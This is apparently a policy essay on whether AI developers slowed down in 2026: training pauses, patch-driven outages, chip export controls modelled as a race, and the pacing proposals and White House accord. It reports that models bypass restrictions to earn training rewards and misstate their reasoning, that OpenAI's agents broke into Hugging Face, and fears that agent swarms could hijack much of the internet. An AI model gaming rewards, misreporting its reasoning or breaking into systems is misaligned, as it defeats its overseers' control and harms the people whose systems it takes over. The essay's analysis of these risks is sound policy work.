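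Visibility, one of Hedlund's conditions, is part of the explanation. OpenAI's monitors aim to raise an alarm within half an hour of suspicious behavior, while developers learn about other people's patching much more slowly. An escaped agent also quickly brings its developer bad publicity and legal trouble. California has accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). A company held responsible for the escape itself has little reason to relax when the likely victims become harder to hack.

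Concern within the companies also centers on control of the models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a growing gap between what the newest systems can do and what people can control. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that the systems reportedly bypass restrictions to earn rewards in training and sometimes give misleading explanations of their reasoning. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Better software patching outside the companies would not solve these problems, though it might limit the damage if control failed.

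The pauses show some restraint, so a reader who doubted that developers were holding back much over safety would have to revise that view for 2026. They also suggest a limit on any risk compensation, because a developer cannot use outside defenses to recover more time than it gave up over safety. Each pause lasted between about eleven days and a few months. Developers hold back more than this in total, since they also use computing power for monitoring and restrict what customers can do. The total could grow further if Anthropic extends its delay in January.

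OpenAI's pace did respond to protection in one respect, since it resumed training once it had strengthened its own barriers. Allowing training to continue is part of the barriers' purpose, but doing so is dangerous if a company overestimates them, as OpenAI seems to have done before September 20. Outside defenses would then have to limit the harm, and in November there was reason to doubt how well those defenses were working.

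### The outages of November 2026

Over about a week in mid-November, several large American systems failed one after another. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* dates most of the failures, though accounts of the Microsoft outage differ by a day.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 or 12 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer |
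| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | A new router and a data overload, with the root cause still unclear four days later |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |

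Officials denied that a cyberattack caused the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to many organizations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. AI models had contributed to that rush by finding so many flaws. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the failures at the NSA and the banks. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws that Mythos had exposed. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October update, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*.

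Even a careful organization will have more accidents if it makes that many more fixes. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be 16 percent with 170 fixes and 75 percent with 1,400. The risk per fix has probably risen too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there are so many updates that staff don't always have time to test each one fully.

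Patching may not explain every outage. Microsoft denied that AI or AI agents had caused its failure but did not say what its network fix was for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that the outages shared a cause but would not rule it out. Separately, someone breached an unclassified CIA system, according to a person familiar with the incident.

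If the official account is broadly right, the organizations had mostly been damaging their own systems while defending them. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, calls the absence of an attack "the scary part". Installing patches quickly may break something, but waiting leaves a known flaw open. Waiting had also become more dangerous. Google warned on November 16 that attackers were using AI to study software updates, work out which flaws the updates fixed, and build attacks on those flaws without human help.

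No developer is publicly known to have changed its pace because of the outages. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, the day the NSA and Apple reported their failures, and put a version of Sol into ChatGPT six days later. Press accounts of OpenAI's November 18 safety document describe only the company's own training environments, pauses and release criteria. Anthropic announced its training delay after the outages, but its October prospectus shows that it had decided on the delay before they happened.

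This is only modest evidence that developers ignore outside defenses. OpenAI had probably prepared its launch long before the first outage, and it had little time to judge what the failures meant. It could also reasonably have thought that a delay would not help, because the flaws already existed and models on sale could find them. Defenders might even have wanted a better model to test their patches. Outages caused by hurried repairs can also be a sign that defenses are improving, though the outages themselves do harm.

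Steinhauer expects the number of discoveries and patches to peak and then decline as organizations fix the underlying problems in their software. He compares the current disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack. If he is right, developers will eventually face fewer flaws and outages. A company that disregarded bad news about patching might still cite good news to support releasing more. OpenAI could release more without changing its written policy, by letting more people into Daybreak Blue or blocking fewer hacking requests in the ordinary version of Astra.

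## Chip export controls and the calls to slow down

Chip export controls address the fear that a careful developer will lose to a careless one, whereas patches and vaccines reduce the damage when a developer moves too fast. The United States restricts which AI chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. If that keeps Chinese developers behind, American developers can spend longer on safety without anyone in China overtaking them.

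By this argument, export controls should make American developers more cautious. Risk compensation predicts the reverse, because controls also make a hostile state less likely to build a dangerous model, and developers who feel safer as a result might build faster.

### How a lead could pay for caution

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was already calling for stronger chip export controls before DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he predicted that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have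 such AI, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei did not mention using any of that lead to be more cautious. The following month, the host of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, asked how he had come to support export controls after years of warnings about races. He answered that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. By September 2026 he had explicitly connected a lead to caution. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as wanting a lead "as large as possible" because it would provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

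The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. The controls keep enough chips out of China.
2. The shortage of chips keeps Chinese models behind for as long as the slowdown lasts.
3. American developers and officials know roughly how large the lead is, and trust it.
4. They use some of the lead to go more slowly, instead of trying to extend it.

The race model shows why a lead might have this effect. Suppose the loser gets nothing and no ceiling limits the American developers. Each of them then raises *C* until

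1/*C* − 1/*T* = 1/*S*,

where *T* is the sum of all the developers' choices and *S* is again other people's safety work. The left side is the proportional gain in a developer's chance of winning if it goes slightly further, and the right side is the proportional loss in the chance of survival.

At *S* = 2, one American and one Chinese developer each choose *C* = 1. If chip controls hold the Chinese developer to *C* = 0.25, the American developer slows to *C* = 0.59, because it is likely to win anyway and gains less by going further. The table adds a case with two American developers.

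| | Each American *C*, no controls | Each American *C*, with controls | Survival, no controls | Survival, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American developer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Two American developers | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

With two American developers, the controls reduce each one's pace by only about a sixth, because the two still compete with each other. If they could agree to act as one, they would choose a pace of 0.59 between them. Export controls protect a country's lead, but a company also has to worry about domestic rivals with the same access to chips. Anthropic's written policy reflects this by tying its duty to delay to its lead over all competitors, not just Chinese ones.

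### Chip sales and the gap between models

Some restricted chips have always gotten past the controls. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei thought that some were of a type still legal to export, that others had probably shipped before a ban in October 2023, and that the rest had been smuggled in. He took this mix as evidence that the controls were working, since a company free to buy any chip would have bought only the best ones. He also argued that tens of thousands of chips are much easier to smuggle than the millions that the most powerful AI would need.

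Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues instead that the controls may have sped up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei had already argued that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, and that American companies would soon apply the same methods with far more chips.

In 2026 the controls were weaker than he wanted. In April, Smith (2026) wrote in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that President Trump had "significantly loosened" the limits on chip sales, though they still kept the best chips from Chinese buyers. The limits on chipmaking machines were less controversial, but ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* criticized the "basically zero movement" toward closing their loopholes. In June, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department issued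 an emergency fix for a loophole involving companies' overseas subsidiaries, but a gap involving foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, stayed open.

Even so, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses that estimate to work out how much room the United States has to slow down. IFP estimates that so large an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about half that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, puts the average gap at seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. The true gap may be a couple of months longer, because Epoch dates models by release and American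 companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, probably explains much of the difference. IFP credits it with about 6.5 months of Chinese progress. Chinese developers can also buy training data for less a few months after American companies have paid full price. Anthropic traced 151 million exchanges with Claude to a campaign by Alibaba, and in July 2026 Amodei called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison 2026). Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

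A US lead of seven to nine months is too short for the slowdown Amodei (2026) has in mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI models became critically capable, but he also wrote that if the United States slowed by more than its lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. The United States could gain that time without falling behind only if Chinese developers also slowed down or its lead grew.

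Chinese developers might slow down without intending to. If copying American models saves them six months, and American companies hold each model back for six more months before release, Chinese developers get the material to copy six months later. The gap between the two might hardly change. But delaying releases does nothing to prevent AI systems inside the companies from speeding up the training of their successors, which is the danger that worries Amodei most.

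Cutting the computing power used for AI research would address that danger directly, and may shrink the lead less than it seems. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so on IFP's estimate each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American developers gave up half their computing power, their lead from chips would fall from 13 months to just under 10. Distillation would then reduce it to about five months if it still closed half the gap, or to about three if it still closed 6.5 months of it. The United States would still be ahead, but with little room for a second cut. These numbers are rough because they rest on how capabilities have scaled with computing power in the past, and automated research could change that.

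### How large a lead is large enough

A lead makes a country more cautious only if people there believe they have one. Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, heard several people in Washington argue that stricter chip controls would make the United States comfortable with slowing down. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be far enough.

Qian thinks fear shapes perceptions of America's lead over China more than measurements do. For example, people worry about China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's, but Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so the extra electricity doesn't give them much more usable computing power. People also worry about Chinese researchers going home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If worries like these make any lead feel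 too small, getting ahead first will always be a reason not to slow down.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, described the United States as "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that "every month counts". By his reasoning, each month should count for less if the lead were much larger, as the argument for controls assumes. Yet he also wanted to let Nvidia sell all but its latest generation of chips to China, which would probably shrink the lead. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds the two positions hard to reconcile. Mark Zuckerberg likewise cited American leadership when he opposed any policy that would delay models "even by a month".

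Anthropic, which has supported controls more strongly than many of its competitors, usually describes the lead as something to extend:

- **March 2025.** The company paired stronger chip controls with a call for more energy to run AI, and urged "decisive action to maintain technological leadership", according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*.
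- **July 2025.** Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* warned that selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance".
- **December 2025.** In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at the company, discussed America's "ability to maintain and extend that lead".
- **2026.** In a paper on the US-China competition, Anthropic hoped for "a commanding lead by 2028" and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It also wanted to avoid a "neck-and-neck" race, which is the nearest of these statements to the argument about caution.

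None of these is an example of risk compensation. Anthropic wanted both the controls and its own AI development to help it stay ahead. It did not argue that the controls had made the world safer and so allowed it to build faster. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published with the June executive order, similarly presents innovation and cybersecurity as joint achievements and does not argue that better security makes a faster pace safe. In public, people have used the security of models and chips mainly to argue for protecting the lead.

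The statements do make it harder to believe that companies will use a lead to be more cautious. Amodei himself wrote in 2025 that when training becomes cheaper, companies don't spend less, and the savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". He was writing about money, but a company could use spare months in the same way.

The events of 2026 fit neither theory well. Trump had loosened the chip controls by April, and between August and November OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed training. If the controls were what allowed the companies to be cautious, loosening them should have made the companies less cautious. Risk compensation predicts more caution when a protection weakens, and the companies did become more cautious, but they attributed their decisions to their own models and security, and nobody mentioned chip sales.

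### Who would decide that the slowdown is over

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They called on the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

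Press accounts differ on how much the employees wanted. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, said they had asked for tools to slow down if that ever became necessary. Nolan's account is closer to the sentence MLex quotes, in which the employees ask for the ability to set a pace but don't name one or say what conditions would start or end a slowdown.

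In late July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). This is the clearest public statement by the head of a frontier developer that society's defenses should affect the pace of AI.

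If Altman meant it literally, it is also a plan to speed up once defenses improve. Suppose society needs 12 months to harden against a new ability, and OpenAI waits until it has. If governments then spend more and finish in six months, OpenAI releases the model six months sooner, and society is no better defended on the day of release than it would have been. The public would still be safer than if OpenAI had never waited, and many people would be happy with that. But someone who had paid for the faster hardening to reduce the risk would be disappointed.

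But Altman was speaking on a podcast, and he said only that developers "may have to" do this. He did not say how to measure hardening. OpenAI paused training in August and September, then resumed after strengthening its own protections.

Amodei's essay of September 12 sets a different test. He had become convinced that developers must slow down because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and because of what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that:

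- each frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law gets in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

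Amodei wanted the extra year or two mainly for alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when more than a thousand people signed a letter asking for one, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he had for the time, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more thorough testing. He also wanted the public to have longer to debate how to use AI.

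Amodei defines pacing as companies taking "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", with outside evaluators confirming that they have. Better-patched hospitals would not meet that condition, but they would reduce the damage from the attack he feared, since a swarm can hijack only computers it can break into. A reader could therefore argue from his own example that patching should shorten the slowdown. However, Amodei's stated reason for taking the time is to work on the models, and he plans to go faster once developers understand their models better. Under his plan, the pace would depend on developers' safeguards.

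### The replies and the White House accord

Altman wrote the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, backed the call too. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but "the direction is correct", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

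President Trump rejected the calls to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* reports that he called the whole thing a conspiracy. His slogan leaves no room for the argument that it is worth giving up some of a lead to slow down. A country in a winner-takes-all race might still slow down if it were sure of winning, but few people in Washington seem sure of that.

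The Chinese reaction exposed a conflict in Amodei's plan to keep restrictions on chips, chipmaking machines and distillation while eventually reaching an agreement with China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Controls may give the US time to be cautious but make it harder to persuade China to do the same. Amodei could answer that China has more reason to negotiate if it is behind, but so far China has treated the restrictions as a grievance.

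On September 29, Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
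- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the people doing all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The four layers all concern a company's own safeguards, and none limits how fast it may train or release models.

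Zuckerberg called the commitment "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He could sign without changing his view that delay was dangerous, because the accord did not call for any.

Some of what Amodei proposed has happened since. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small part of the international coordination he wanted. In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development and govern the industry's overall pace.

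Amodei still wanted the United States to maintain its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backed the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. ChinaTalk describes the MATCH Act as applying chipmaking controls to China as a whole and pressuring allies to comply. Mowshowitz supports the bills but doubts the larger strategy. He argues that Anthropic also encourages other companies to race by trying to lead the field in order to set an example of safety.

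According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argued that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This was the first time a leading developer publicly treated the existing lead, rather than a larger future one, as big enough to give some of it up. If every American developer matched Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks and Chinese developers did not slow down, the delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China.
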